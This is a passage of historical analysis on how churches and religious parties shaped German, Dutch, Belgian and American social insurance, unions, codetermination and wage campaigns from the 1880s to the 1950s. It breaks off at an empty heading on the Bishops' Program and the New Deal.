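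In the October 1881 election, the Conservatives, Free Conservatives and National Liberals fell from a combined 213 seats to 122, partly because the National Liberals had split. The Centre won 100 seats and became the largest party. In an imperial message that November, the government said that associations could help with tasks too large for the state alone (reprinted in German History in Documents and Images, *Die Kaiserliche Botschaft Kaiser Wilhelms I. zur Sozialpolitik*). Its second accident bill, in 1882, accordingly proposed national associations of firms with similar risks instead of the imperial office.

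The second bill still kept the subsidy, which the government hoped to finance through state monopolies on tobacco and spirits. This made the subsidy a dispute about parliament's power as well as about workers, since monopoly revenue would make the government less dependent on the Reichstag's consent. The Centre had fought over the same point in 1879, when it agreed to Bismarck's tariffs on the condition that most of the new revenue went to the states. The Reichstag rejected the tobacco monopoly in 1882, and a committee removed the subsidy from the accident bill the following year.

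The third bill, in 1884, contained no subsidy. Conservatives, Centre deputies and National Liberals passed it. Employers in each industry had to form associations, which collected the contributions and paid the compensation. An Imperial Insurance Office supervised the associations and heard appeals, and the states could have their own supervisory offices, as southern deputies had requested. Bismarck came to like the associations and hoped to build an occupational chamber on them that would compete with the Reichstag, but he never did.

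### The divided vote of 1889

Bismarck wanted taxes to cover the whole cost of old-age and disability pensions. His officials told him this was unrealistic because the Empire lacked the revenue, federalist deputies would resist, and contributions were already working for sickness and accident insurance. But they kept a subsidy, since contributions alone would have taken too much out of wages.

By then Bismarck had a friendlier Reichstag, because the two conservative parties and the National Liberals had formed an alliance, the Cartel, and won a majority in the 1887 election. Windthorst and most of the Centre opposed the pension bill, mainly because of the subsidy. In his May speech Bismarck counted the Centre among the parties that wanted to preserve the state, and asked all of those parties to break with the Social Democrats, Poles and left-liberals who were voting against the bill.

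On 24 May 1889 the Reichstag passed the bill by 185 votes to 165. Most of the Cartel voted for it, joined by about a dozen deputies from the Catholic Centre Party around the Bavarian nobleman Georg von Franckenstein. Most of the Centre voted against it and made up a large part of the opposition, alongside the Social Democrats and the left-liberals. The bill would have failed if Franckenstein's group had voted with the rest of their party.

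The Centre majority lost on the subsidy but helped prevent the administration from being centralised in Berlin. The government had wanted to use the employers' associations again. Baden, Bavaria and Saxony proposed regional institutions instead, and a coalition of medium-sized states got the proposal through the Bundesrat against Prussia. When National Liberals and Social Democrats then asked for a single imperial institution, the Centre and many Conservatives defended the regional plan.

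Catholic Answers' *Center Party* credits the party with "eager and encouraging assistance" to social insurance. That reasonably describes the Centre's role in 1883, when it joined the Conservatives and National Liberals in passing the sickness law, and in 1884, once the subsidy had been dropped, but it does not fit the 1889 vote.

### Lohmann, Wagner and Stoecker

Protestants worked on the laws from inside the government. Theodor Lohmann, the official who later secretly drafted the Sunday rest bill, was a Lutheran from Hanover active in the Inner Mission, the main network of Protestant charities. Bismarck was ill while Lohmann and his colleagues prepared the sickness insurance bill and did not know its details. He called it a foisted child and complained that it left too much room for voluntary arrangements.

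Lohmann had left that room deliberately. He believed that workers who ran their own funds would learn responsibility and find a place in society, and he took care that no existing fund had to close. The practical arguments were that members of a small fund could tell who was pretending to be ill and that people in one trade faced similar risks. The government also built on existing funds to avoid giving workers a new legal way to organise while socialist organisations were banned.

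Lohmann and Bismarck broke in 1883 over accident insurance. The encyclopedia article *Theodor Lohmann* explains that Lohmann wanted workers to take a direct part in the scheme, while Bismarck wanted associations of employers with a state subsidy. Lohmann then had no role in social insurance for seven years. Although he served the state all his life, he was closer to the Catholic Centre Party than to Bismarck on insurance, which complicates the usual picture of Lutherans as comfortable with a strong state.

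Adolf Wagner, an economist at the University of Berlin, had much more confidence in the state. He spoke on the social question to a Protestant church assembly in 1871, and in 1881 he campaigned for the tobacco monopoly to raise money for the poor. His ideas influenced the programme of the Christian Social Workers' Party, which Adolf Stoecker, a preacher at the imperial court, founded in Berlin in January 1878. The programme included compulsory funds for widows, orphans, the disabled and the old, three years before Bismarck's first insurance bill. Stoecker hoped to win workers back from the Social Democrats, but fewer than 1,500 Berliners voted for the party in the summer of 1878.

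Stoecker found a larger audience by attacking Jews. In a speech of September 1879, "Our Demands on Modern Jewry", he blamed Jews for the power of finance and the press, and demanded a limit on the number of Jewish judges and the removal of Jewish teachers from elementary schools. He signed a petition asking the government to restrict Jewish immigration and keep Jews out of positions of authority. Craftsmen, shopkeepers and students came to hear him, and in 1881 his party dropped the word "Workers" from its name. Antisemitism was central to his social politics. By blaming Jews for the harm capitalism did, he could attack capitalism without attacking Christian employers or the monarchy. He also helped bring antisemitism into the German Conservative Party, which included it in its 1892 programme.

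Wagner campaigned alongside Stoecker. According to Bowen's *German Theories*, the economist Werner Sombart named both men in 1934 as earlier defenders of "the German philosophy of the state" when explaining his conversion to Nazism. Sombart had an interest in finding respectable predecessors, and belief in state insurance did not by itself lead anyone to Nazism. But Stoecker had shown that a Christian campaign for social reform could also spread hatred of a minority. Some Catholic newspapers had spread such hatred too, by blaming Jews for the Kulturkampf.

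Stoecker's influence is hard to find in the laws. Bismarck called his own policy "practical Christianity" and shared some of Stoecker's aims, but for his own reasons. In 1879 the leaders of the Prussian Protestant church warned pastors to keep out of political agitation. Lohmann, who led no movement, had more effect than Stoecker on what workers received.

### Religion or fear of socialism?

These facts can be reconciled if fear of socialism explains why Germany had social insurance and religion explains the form it took. Bismarck supported the first part of this explanation when he told the Reichstag that without Social Democracy, and the fear it caused, even the modest progress in social reform would not exist.

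Kersting's research shows that the policy failed to take votes from the socialists. Some districts already had many workers in sickness funds and others had few, so he could compare how the socialist vote changed where the 1883 law insured many new people and where it insured few. Over seven elections from 1874 to 1890, the socialists gained more where the law newly insured more workers. A district one standard deviation higher on that measure had an additional gain equal to about 80 per cent of the party's average increase between the elections just before and just after the reform. Kersting suggests that the party became more willing to work for reforms and so kept its reputation as the workers' real advocate. In the 1880s, Berlin's police chief had also reported that workers credited the socialists with the new laws.

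This result doesn't refute the view that Bismarck wanted to weaken socialism, since a policy can fail to achieve its purpose. But that motive only partly explains the laws. Baare and other industrialists wanted an end to liability suits, and *Problem Pressure*, a study of the period's politics, points out that the patchwork of local funds needed reform anyway. Bismarck also wanted to strengthen the Empire. Without the socialist threat, he might have had to offer less or wait longer, but some kind of accident insurance was still likely.

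The evidence that religion shaped the form of German social insurance is strongest for the state subsidy. The Reichstag rejected the subsidy in 1881 and 1883, when Bismarck needed the Catholic Centre Party, and accepted it in 1889, when he had the Cartel's support. But the Liberals shared the Centre's objections, which weakens even this evidence. The old funds and Lohmann's convictions influenced sickness insurance more than the Centre did. The governments of the medium-sized states, including overwhelmingly Protestant Saxony, had the most influence on the regional pension institutions.

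When Austria, a largely Catholic country, copied the German accident law in 1887, it rejected occupational associations and set up regional institutions instead. Federalist deputies there thought the associations would strengthen the central state, whereas in Germany they had been the alternative to a central office. Both the Austrian federalists and the German Centre distrusted central government. If Catholic teaching had determined the form of insurance, the two countries' insurance systems should have been more alike.

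### Unemployment insurance in 1927

None of Bismarck's laws covered unemployment, the risk most closely connected with machines. After the First World War the government paid relief, but only to unemployed people who could show need. In early 1926 about two million Germans were out of work. Many people blamed the "rationalisation" of industry, meaning new machinery and work organised to go faster, although a slump had also cut demand.

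Heinrich Brauns, the minister of labour, was a Catholic priest and a Centre Party politician. He had been a curate in the mining district around Essen and then spent two decades in the Catholic social movement. He remained minister through a series of short-lived cabinets from 1920 to 1928, which gave him time to prepare a law that no single coalition could have finished.

The Reichstag passed the unemployment insurance law in July 1927 with more than 350 votes in favour and 47 against. Workers and employers each paid half of a contribution of 3 per cent of wages. An unemployed worker who had paid in for long enough could claim benefit as a right, normally for up to 26 weeks. The lowest-paid received a larger share of their former wage, and workers with dependants received supplements.

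A national institution ran both the insurance and the job centres, governed by equal numbers of representatives of workers, employers and public authorities. The Centre had helped to defeat an imperial insurance office in 1881, but now one of its ministers created one. The party's position had changed as it gained power. In 1881 it faced a chancellor who had recently jailed Catholic bishops, but by 1927 it had sat in nearly every government since the revolution of 1918. Shared control also made the new office easier to accept than Bismarck's plan.

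Brauns deserves much of the credit for the law's details and for winning a conservative coalition's support, but the demand for it came from a wider group. The unions wanted a legal right to benefits, the Social Democrats voted for the bill while in opposition, and the 1919 constitution already promised support to people who could not find work.

The 3 per cent contribution could support about 800,000 unemployed people, with a reserve for a temporary crisis. By early 1930 more than three million were out of work, and the institution needed loans from the government. The parties could not agree whether to raise contributions or cut benefits, and in March 1930 that dispute brought down the last Weimar government with a parliamentary majority.

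## How did Christian unions and parties build institutions shared by employers and workers?

Shared institutions like Brauns's unemployment office became common in Western Europe after 1945, and Christian unions and parties had spent decades arguing for them. The unions and parties hoped that workers and employers who sat on the same bodies would stop treating each other as enemies. This plan needed unions that rejected class struggle, and Christian workers had to found most of those themselves.

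### Christian unions beside socialist ones

Some Catholic workers formed their own unions before Leo XIII advised it in 1891. Catholic cotton workers in Ghent formed an openly anti-socialist union in 1886. In 1894 a Catholic miner, August Brust, founded a Christian miners' union in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district. At a congress in Mainz in 1899, the German Christian unions agreed to admit both Catholics and Protestants and to stay out of party politics. But the overwhelming majority of their members were Catholic, as Tacchi notes in *Gewerkschaftsstreit e socialismo*.

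Germany also had a smaller group of liberal unions. The yearly figures in *Mitgliederentwicklung gewerkschaftlicher Spitzenverbände* cover all three groups.

| | Socialist unions | Christian unions | Liberal unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 680,427 | 76,744 | 91,661 |
| 1912 | 2,559,781 | 350,930 | 109,225 |
| 1920 | 8,032,057 | 1,105,894 | 225,998 |
| 1931 | 4,134,902 | 577,512 | 149,804 |

The Christian unions had 9 per cent of these members in 1900 and about 12 per cent in each of the later years. They gave the Centre Party a working-class wing, but could seldom bargain for a whole industry without the socialists.

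*Crisis behind the Figures* (Faniel, 2012) reports that Belgium's socialist party set up a union confederation in 1898, and that Catholics and liberals responded by founding their own. The Catholic Party had governed the country since 1884, so Catholic workers were organising under a government of their own faith, according to 1914-1918-online's *Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Belgium)*. The Christian unions were strongest in Flanders. In the 1920s nearly nine in ten of their members spoke Dutch, while most heavy industry was in French-speaking Wallonia. They overtook the socialists in 1958, and by 2010 they had 1.67 million members to the socialists' 1.5 million. Belgium is the only European country where a Christian confederation is the largest.

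Dutch workers had separate Catholic, Protestant and socialist union federations. Around 1920 the socialists had roughly 250,000 members, the Catholics 140,000 and the Protestants nearly 70,000, so the two religious federations together were close to the socialist one in size.

### Could Catholics join Protestants, or strike?

Some bishops saw unions that mixed Catholics and Protestants as a threat to the faith. One such union, Unitas, had formed in the Dutch textile towns. *Nieuwe encycliek 'Singulari quadam'* reports that the Dutch bishops banned these unions, most recently in a letter from the archbishop in April 1912.

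The German bishops disagreed about how Catholic workers should organise. One camp, associated with Berlin and led by Cardinal Georg Kopp of Breslau, wanted them to organise in trade sections of Catholic workers' associations, guided by the clergy. The other, associated with Cologne, supported the mixed Christian unions. The Catholic workers' associations in the Berlin federation had 125,614 members in 1912, according to the official figures in *Konfessionelle Arbeiter- und Arbeiterinnenvereine*, but they were closer to parish clubs than to unions.

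The dispute was also about who could call a strike. In *Singulari Quadam* (September 1912), Pope Pius X argued that wages, hours and strikes were moral questions before they were economic ones, so nobody could settle them "apart from ecclesiastical authority". He preferred purely Catholic associations because he feared that workers in mixed Catholic-Protestant unions would slip into a vague Christianity that belonged to no church. Catholic associations could still form a cartel with Protestant ones when they needed to act together. But the mixed unions were already much larger than the Catholic associations, and several bishops had warned him that a ban would do serious harm. He agreed to tolerate mixed unions in Germany, provided that their Catholic members also joined a Catholic workers' association and that the bishops monitored the unions.

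The Christian unions held a special congress in Essen that November. In the *Resolution des außerordentlichen Kongresses der Christlichen Gewerkschaften in Essen* (1912), the delegates declined to discuss the pope's principles because they said these were not a union's business. They pointed out that he had expressly allowed Catholics to join the Christian unions, and that Germany had no purely Catholic industrial region where a purely Catholic union could work. Employers negotiated across the whole country, so unions had to as well. The delegates also claimed the same independence that farmers' cooperatives, doctors' associations and industrial cartels already had. The unions then carried on as before, as the delegates had announced they would.

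### The plan in *Quadragesimo Anno*

In May 1931, forty years after *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Pius XI published a plan for organising the whole economy, whereas the earlier debate had been about how Catholics should organise. The German Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Breuning drafted much of the text.

In *Quadragesimo anno*, Pius XI (1931) regretted the loss of the old associations, as Leo XIII and Kuyper had, but he stressed that the state had taken on all their work and could not cope with it. He also thought the labour market divided employers and workers into two armies. He wanted everyone in an industry or profession, employers and workers alike, to belong to one self-governing body, much as everyone who lives in a town belongs to the town.

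The joint bodies Pius XI proposed would put the common interest of the industry first. Employers and workers could deliberate and decide separately on matters that particularly affected one side. Members could choose their form of government. Ordinary unions and employers' associations would remain free and would prepare the way for the joint bodies. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the state would supervise these bodies but not do their work. Pius XI did not explain who would break a deadlock between the two sides, or whether workers could still strike.

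Pius XI then described, without naming it, the system Mussolini had set up in Italy. The state recognised one union for each occupation, everyone in the occupation paid dues to it, and strikes and lockouts were illegal. He found "obvious advantages" in this, including peace between classes and the repression of socialist organisations. He added that some people feared the state was replacing free activity and serving political ends. Catholics could therefore read the encyclical as a defence of free associations against the state or as cautious approval of a dictatorship's labour policy.

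### Austria and Portugal

Engelbert Dollfuss, the Christian Social chancellor of Austria, imposed an authoritarian version of corporatism. He had governed without parliament since March 1933. In February 1934 his forces defeated a Social Democratic uprising, and he banned the party and its unions. The constitution of 1 May 1934 declared Austria a Christian state on a corporative basis and provided for occupational bodies to cover the whole economy. The country's bishops supported him.

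Austria's Christian unions had been weak in industry. They had 100,606 members in 1932, according to Austria-Forum's *Christliche Gewerkschaften*, and many were civil servants, office staff, farm labourers or domestic servants. The socialist unions had about half a million members. The government then created a single official union, appointed Christian unionists to lead it, and in effect prohibited strikes. Of the seven planned occupational bodies, only those for farming and the public service existed by the time Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

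António de Oliveira Salazar, an economics professor who had been active in Catholic student politics, became prime minister of Portugal in 1932. His labour statute of 1933 borrowed heavily from Mussolini's labour charter as well as from Catholic teaching. The government dissolved independent unions, set up official ones and banned strikes. The corporations meant to bring workers and employers together did not appear until the late 1950s.

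In both countries, rulers suppressed free unions immediately but built the bodies shared by employers and workers slowly or not at all. This departed from Pius XI's text, which supported free associations. But he had also praised the repression of socialists, which makes it hard to argue that the two regimes simply misread him. Whatever the arrangement's name in the constitution, employers had little reason to bargain with workers in an official union, because those workers could not refuse to work.

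### The Dutch and Belgian bargains

During the German occupation, Dutch employers and union leaders met secretly to plan for peacetime. In May 1945 they founded the Labour Foundation, a private body in which Catholic, Protestant and socialist unions met with the corresponding employers' associations. It advised the government on wages, which a state board of mediators had to approve. The unions accepted low wage increases while the country rebuilt, and in return gained a regular say in economic policy.

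In 1950 a coalition of the Dutch Catholic and Labour parties created the Social and Economic Council. Unions and employers each filled 15 of its 45 seats, and the government appointed independent experts to the other 15. Ministers had to ask its advice on major social and economic measures. The same law allowed individual industries to set up boards that could make binding rules. These boards were the closest any democracy came to the vocational bodies Pius XI had proposed. Farming, food and small retail trades set them up, but most large manufacturers did not.

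Belgian unionists and employers also negotiated in secret from 1941, brought together by Henri Fuss, a socialist official whom the Germans had dismissed. Catholic employers had supported consultation before the war, but many would have preferred joint occupational organisations of employers and workers. Instead the two sides stayed separate and agreed to negotiate. They signed their draft in April 1944, and a socialist minister used it as the basis for compulsory social security after the liberation. Canon van Vlaanderen's *The Social Pact* attributes the employers' willingness partly to the strength of the Communists, who had gained prestige in the resistance.

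Dambre (1985), in *Ontstaansgeschiedenis van de ondernemingsraden in België (1944-1949)*, describes the pact as an exchange. Workers would get social security and a legal basis for sharing in management, and employers would get industrial peace and help raising productivity. Joint bodies followed at every level, from a national economic council to works councils in larger firms.

Religious organisations were only partly responsible for these institutions. Socialists were central in both countries, and the occupation had given employers and workers a common enemy. Catholic teaching mattered mainly by giving Catholic employers and workers a reason to accept arrangements that socialists wanted for other reasons. Unlike their Austrian and Portuguese predecessors, the Dutch and Belgian bodies relied on unions that could strike.

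### How German workers gained seats on company boards

Germany went furthest in giving workers a formal share in running firms. Codetermination is the legal right of employees to take part in a firm's decisions, through works councils or seats on its board. A large German company has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers.

The idea had socialist as well as Catholic roots. A 1920 German law had established works councils, which the Nazis later abolished, and socialist unions had campaigned for "economic democracy" in the 1920s. In 1947, when British occupation authorities controlled the Ruhr steel industry, workers received half the seats on the supervisory boards of the newly separated steel companies. The old owners, who feared dismantling and nationalisation, had offered the unions a share in control. The unions then wanted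 the new West German state to write equal representation into law and extend it to other industries.

In September 1949 the national Catholic congress met at Bochum, in the Ruhr. Its resolution called codetermination in social, personnel and economic matters "a natural right in the order willed by God" and asked for a law. *The Social Doctrine of the Church and the Economic Management of Enterprises* (Dion, 1951) reports that the employers among the delegates had proposed it. *Die Bochumer Beschlüsse* (Deus, 1950) reports that the executive of the DGB, the main union federation, issued a circular welcoming the congress's decisions as a moral foundation for its work. Deus also stressed that such a congress had no teaching authority and that its decisions bound nobody's conscience.

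Church leaders soon narrowed the claim. Cardinal Josef Frings of Cologne explained within days that "natural right" meant only that codetermination was highly fitting. He said managers had to be free to handle day-to-day business, and that in economic matters workers might simply receive more information or access to company records. But he thought workers must have a say in closures. A Catholic conference in Munich that November proposed that each firm negotiate its own arrangement, within minimum terms set by the state.

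Pope Pius XII was more doubtful. In May 1949 he told Catholic employers that the owner of the means of production must "remain the master in economic decisions". His broadcast to the Bochum congress, *Radiomessaggio di Sua Santità Pio XII al 73° Congresso di Cattolici Tedeschi* (1949), recommended vocational bodies and did not mention codetermination. In it he even hoped that the "organisations of self-help", presumably including unions, could one day stop their work. In June 1950 he wrote that neither the labour contract nor the nature of a firm necessarily gave workers a right to economic co-management. He was especially worried that organisations outside the firm, which in Germany meant the DGB, would exercise such a right.

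Both sides of the codetermination debate could now cite Catholic statements, with opponents quoting the pope and supporters quoting the Bochum resolution. The council of the Protestant Church in Germany backed codetermination in August 1950. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) included both Catholics and Protestants, and its labour wing had many former Christian unionists. But the CDU governed with the Free Democrats, who opposed giving workers equal seats on supervisory boards.

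The unions broke the deadlock by threatening to strike. In November 1950 about 96 per cent of the metalworkers who voted in a ballot backed a strike, and the miners voted similarly in January. Adenauer negotiated with Hans Böckler, the DGB's chairman, and they agreed on terms days before the strike was due. The Bundestag, the West German parliament, passed the law in April 1951 with Social Democratic support. The DGB then sought equal seats throughout large-scale industry, but this time Adenauer refused. A two-day newspaper strike in May 1952 angered the public without changing the outcome, and the second law gave workers much less than the first.

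| | Law of 1951 | Law of 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose boards it covered | Coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | Most other joint-stock companies, and limited companies with more than 500 employees |
| Seats on the supervisory board | Equal numbers for workers and shareholders, plus one neutral member | One-third for workers |
| Management board | A labour director, whom the workers' side could block | No equivalent |

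The difference between the two laws suggests that union pressure determined how much power workers got. Steelworkers had won equal seats two years before the Bochum congress, so the congress cannot explain them, and Catholic support did not secure equal seats in other industries in 1952. The congress probably made it easier for a Christian Democratic chancellor to sign the 1951 agreement, since nobody could dismiss the demand as merely socialist. The weaker 1952 law was closer to what Frings and the pope would accept, but employers and the Free Democrats wanted it weak for their own reasons.

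### What workers could decide about new machines

The 1952 law also required works councils in private workplaces with at least five employees. Unless a collective agreement settled the matter, the employer needed the council's consent on daily starting and finishing times, holiday schedules, piece rates and new methods of pay. A faster machine usually meant new piece rates, so the council could bargain over how much of the gain went to the workers who ran it.

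The council had much less control over whether the firm introduced the machine. In firms with more than 100 employees, a joint economic committee had a right to information about production methods. The law also gave councils a say in major changes that could seriously harm the workforce, including fundamentally new working methods. But it exempted methods that were obviously in line with technical progress, an exception that could cover most new machinery. Even where the right applied, the council could not stop the change. If mediation failed and the employer went ahead without a compelling reason, workers who lost their jobs could claim compensation.

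Workers in coal and steel had more influence, because boards with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives voted on large investments and the labour director took part in planning. Faniel writes that Belgian unions had explicitly accepted, under the Social Pact, that management alone would decide on investment, rationalisation and the organisation of work. Their works councils received information and gave advice.

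Catholic thinkers made a similar distinction. Gérard Dion, a priest who taught at Laval University in Quebec, tried to reconcile Pius XII with supporters of codetermination by sorting a firm's decisions according to whom they affected. He left finance, buildings, raw materials and the choice of product to the owner. The owner had to negotiate over wages, safety, layoffs and the "speed of machines" because these affected workers directly. By this test, an employer could buy a machine without consulting anyone but had to negotiate over its speed and any layoffs it caused.

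Since 1972, German works councils have had a right of joint decision over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and since 2021 they have been able to call in an expert when an employer introduces AI. Still, the Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* concludes that codetermination mostly helps employers and workers exchange information and gives workers influence over their immediate conditions. It has historically supplemented unions and central bargaining and has seldom been a major source of power by itself.

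### Did separate Christian unions weaken labour?

Socialists complained from the start that Christian unions split the workforce and helped employers. Their best evidence comes from the Ruhr coalfield. In 1905 the Christian miners' union joined the socialist, liberal and Polish unions in a strike of about 200,000 men. The owners conceded nothing, but the Prussian government amended the mining law that year to require workers' committees in larger mines. When the other three unions struck again in March 1912, for higher pay, the Christian union called the strike political and refused to take part. The authorities sent troops to protect miners who kept working, and the strike collapsed within two weeks.

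Bishops sometimes deliberately deepened the division. In 1954 the Dutch bishops forbade Catholics to belong to the socialist union federation and threatened to refuse the sacraments to those who did. The socialist federation broke off formal cooperation with the Catholic one for several years.

Yet the complaint assumes that Christian members would otherwise have joined a socialist union, when many might have joined none. Manow and van Kersbergen point out that workers could be mobilised as Catholics, and that parties competing for their votes had to offer them social policy. Brauns's career in the Centre Party and the CDU's labour wing after 1945 support this argument. Workers in these parties could press for reform inside governments that socialists did not lead.

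Belgium is the strongest counterexample to the claim that competition weakens unions. Its Christian, socialist and liberal unions compete for members but often act together in what they call a common front. About 52 per cent of Belgian employees belonged to a union in both 1975 and 2008. In the Netherlands, the share fell from 38 to 19 per cent over the same period, even though the Catholic and socialist federations merged. Faniel attributes the Belgian figure mainly to the unions' role in paying out unemployment benefits, which gives workers a practical reason to join. Rival unions can evidently remain strong if the law supports them, though the Belgian case does not prove that rivalry helps. The Christian confederation won 53.3 per cent of works council seats in the 2024 elections, according to preliminary results in Belga News Agency's *ACV remains largest union, social election results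 show*.

Most German unionists concluded from their own history that Christians and socialists should organize together. The Nazis had destroyed the socialist and Christian unions within weeks of each other in 1933, and after the war former members of both built a single movement independent of parties. Through its federation, the DGB, coal and steel workers won equal board seats in 1951. Some Catholics remained uneasy in the movement. In the DGB's journal, Spliedt (1953), in *Katholische Arbeitervereine und christliche Gewerkschaften*, accused the leaders of the Catholic workers' associations of making impossible demands and suspected that some of them wanted a split. In 1955 Nell-Breuning warned the DGB that the radicalism of its chief economist, Viktor Agartz, could cause one. A separate Christian union movement started that year, according to a chronology by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung,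 a foundation close to the CDU, but it stayed small.

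## What did church campaigns achieve in the United States?

American churches had neither a party like the Centre nor a large union movement of their own. Clergy and lay reformers campaigned on one issue at a time, with whatever allies they could find. Their clearest success came in 1923, when the steel industry agreed to give up the twelve-hour day. Much else they wanted became law in the 1930s, but many other people had wanted it too.

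### Gibbons and the Knights of Labor

A decision in Rome helps explain why the United States had no Catholic unions. The Knights of Labor, the largest American union of the 1880s, had about 700,000 members in 1886, perhaps most of them Catholic. The Knights met in secret, and the Church forbade Catholics to join secret societies such as the Freemasons. The archbishop of Quebec condemned the Knights, and Bishop James Healy of Portland, Maine, then barred members from the sacraments, according to *The Catholic Church and the Knights of Labor*.

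In October 1886, the twelve American archbishops voted 10 to 2 against condemning the Knights of Labor. Church rules required a unanimous decision, so the case went to Rome. James Gibbons, archbishop of Baltimore, was there the following February to become a cardinal, and he submitted a long defence of the Knights. *Cardinal Gibbons and the Knights of Labor* (The American Catholic, 2012) reprints it.

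Gibbons pointed out that the Knights swore no oath and were free to tell the Church everything. Catholics would mix with Protestants in the union, but they already did so at work. He thought unions directed by clergy were neither possible nor necessary in America, where workers, unlike many in Europe, were not hostile to the Church. He was also protecting the Church's position. Both political parties were courting workers, and he warned that if the Church lost ordinary people's affection, the goodwill of a wealthy few would not make up for it.

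Rome agreed in August 1888 to tolerate the Knights, without endorsing them. The union was already collapsing, and *Rome's Decision on the KoL, 1888* puts its membership at 100,000 by 1890. The decision mattered more for later unions. Catholics joined the American Federation of Labor (AFL) in large numbers, and American workers avoided the religious split that helped break the Ruhr miners' strike of 1912. But unlike Dutch and Belgian Catholics, American Catholic reformers had no union federation of their own to bargain with.

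### The Social Gospel and the Social Creed

Protestant ministers were often closer to employers than to factory workers. Washington Gladden, a Congregational minister in Columbus, Ohio, had coal company officers in his congregation when miners in the nearby Hocking Valley went on strike in 1884. He defended the miners' right to a union anyway and urged employers to share their profits. Walter Rauschenbusch, a Baptist, spent eleven years as a pastor on the edge of a New York slum. In *Christianity and the Social Crisis* (1907), he argued that the kingdom of God Jesus preached included a just society on earth, so Christians had to reform institutions as well as individuals.

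In December 1908, the Federal Council of Churches, a new alliance of about thirty Protestant denominations, adopted a statement of these aims called the Social Creed of the Churches. Frank Mason North, a Methodist, proposed it, and Charles Stelzle, a Presbyterian who ministered to New York workers, seconded it, according to Presbyterian Outlook's *The new "Social Creed for the 21st Century"* (2008). In it, the Federal Council of Churches (1908) called for an end to child labour, one day off in seven, a living wage in every industry, and provision for old and injured workers. The council also asked for some protection for workers against "the swift crisis of industrial change", which covers the loss of a trade to machinery.

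The creed did not specify what that protection would be, how much a living wage was in dollars, or who would pay for pensions. Denominations with factory owners among their members could easily accept such a general statement, and ministers could preach from it, but it was too vague for a legislator to turn into a bill.

### The steel inquiry and the twelve-hour day

In September 1919 about 300,000 steelworkers went on strike. United States Steel, which controlled roughly half the industry, refused to meet their unions. The Interchurch World Movement, a short-lived Protestant federation, appointed a commission of inquiry under a Methodist bishop, Francis McConnell. The strike leaders accepted the commission's plan for mediation, but the company rejected it. The strike collapsed in January 1920.

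The Interchurch World Movement's *Report on the Steel Strike of 1919* (1920) drew on statements from 500 workers and official statistics. The commission found that about half the industry's employees worked twelve hours a day, and that about half of those worked seven days a week. The average week was 68.7 hours, more than twenty hours longer than in British steelworks. Nearly three-quarters of workers earned less than government experts thought a family of five needed for minimum comfort. United States Steel had an undistributed surplus of $493 million, more than it had spent on wages and salaries that year.

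Furnaces had to run day and night, but companies could staff them with three shifts instead of two. The commission blamed the long hours on large-scale production that neither unions nor public opinion had restrained. It also found no basis for the companies' claim that the strike was a Bolshevik plot.

Olds (1923) attacked the inquiry at book length in *Analysis of the Interchurch world movement Report on the steel strike*. The commission may have overstated its case in places, but twelve-hour days were undeniably common. Elbert Gary, the chairman of United States Steel, told the Senate that 69,000 of his employees worked them, about 36 per cent of the workforce in the company's mills.

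The Interchurch World Movement ran out of money in 1920, and other groups continued the campaign. Star (Christchurch)'s *American Industries* (1922) reported an engineers' study that found the twelve-hour day was not an economic necessity, and President Warren Harding publicly agreed. But in May 1923 a steel industry committee recommended keeping the twelve-hour day, arguing that shorter shifts would raise prices by 15 per cent, that there were too few workers for a third shift, and that the men did not want the change (Evening Post's *No Eight-Hour Day*, 1923).

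In June the Federal Council, the National Catholic Welfare Council and a conference of rabbis jointly condemned the committee's findings. Time's *How Long?* (1923) put the combined membership of their religious bodies at more than 50 million. Later that month Harding asked the companies to promise a third shift as soon as they could find enough workers (*Letter to Judge E. H. Gary on Abolition of the Twelve-Hour Day*, 1923). He wanted them to act without legislation. By early July they had accepted the change in principle.

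The change applied to about 120,000 of the industry's 480,000 men, who worked in continuous processes. Time's *Steel* reported that unskilled men would earn 50 cents an hour instead of 40, so a day's pay would fall from $4.80 for twelve hours to $4.00 for eight.

Public pressure best explains the industry's reversal, since its costs had hardly changed between May and July. The churches supplied a good part of that pressure, along with the engineers and Harding's administration. The churches had also kept the issue before the public after the unions lost.

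The church campaigns could not make the companies go further. At the end of the 1920s, the Federal Council sent two theology students to survey steel plants. According to figures in Time's *Religion*, the students found that about 7 per cent of the workers studied still had a twelve-hour day, 53.4 per cent worked ten hours or more, and 26.9 per cent worked every day of the week. United States Steel did not recognise a union until 1937.

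### Ryan and the minimum wage

John A. Ryan, a priest, turned Leo XIII's principle of a just wage into a proposal for legislation. In *A Living Wage* (1906), he argued that God had provided the earth to support everyone, so anyone willing to work had a right to a decent living from it. A labourer could get that living only through wages, so the duty to provide it fell on the employer. Since men also had a right to marry, the wage had to support a family, which Ryan thought would take at least $600 a year in an American city.

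If employers would not pay a living wage, John Ryan wanted the state to compel them. Pope Leo XIII had preferred to leave wages to associations or special boards. Ryan knew that many people feared a stronger state, but he replied that unrestrained greed could also destroy people's rights (*John Ryan, "A Living Wage," 1906*).

Massachusetts passed the first American minimum wage law in 1912, and eight more states had followed by the end of 1913. *Who Was John A. Ryan* calls Ryan a critical player in this campaign and credits him with model bills for Minnesota and Wisconsin. In *Minimum-Wage Laws*, however, Florence Kelley, who led the secular National Consumers League, attributed the Wisconsin bill to the economist John R. Commons. Prasch (2010), in *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation*, traces the laws to models in Australia, New Zealand and England.

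Catholic influence is easiest to see in Oregon. Edwin O'Hara, a priest who had studied under Ryan, campaigned for the state's minimum wage law and chaired the commission that set wages under it from 1913. Employers took O'Hara to the Supreme Court, which split evenly in 1917, leaving the law in force.

Most of these laws covered only women and minors, because the courts were more willing to let states protect them than interfere in men's contracts. Ryan's family wage for men therefore did not become law. In 1923 the Supreme Court rejected even the narrower version, ruling five to three in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* that the minimum wage law in Washington, DC, violated freedom of contract. One challenger, Willie Lyons, was a 21-year-old hotel lift operator who had lost her job because the hotel could not legally keep her at her old pay. The Court then struck down the laws of Arizona and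 Arkansas, as *First Minimum Wage Laws* records, and did not reverse itself until 1937.

### The Bishops' Program and the New Deal

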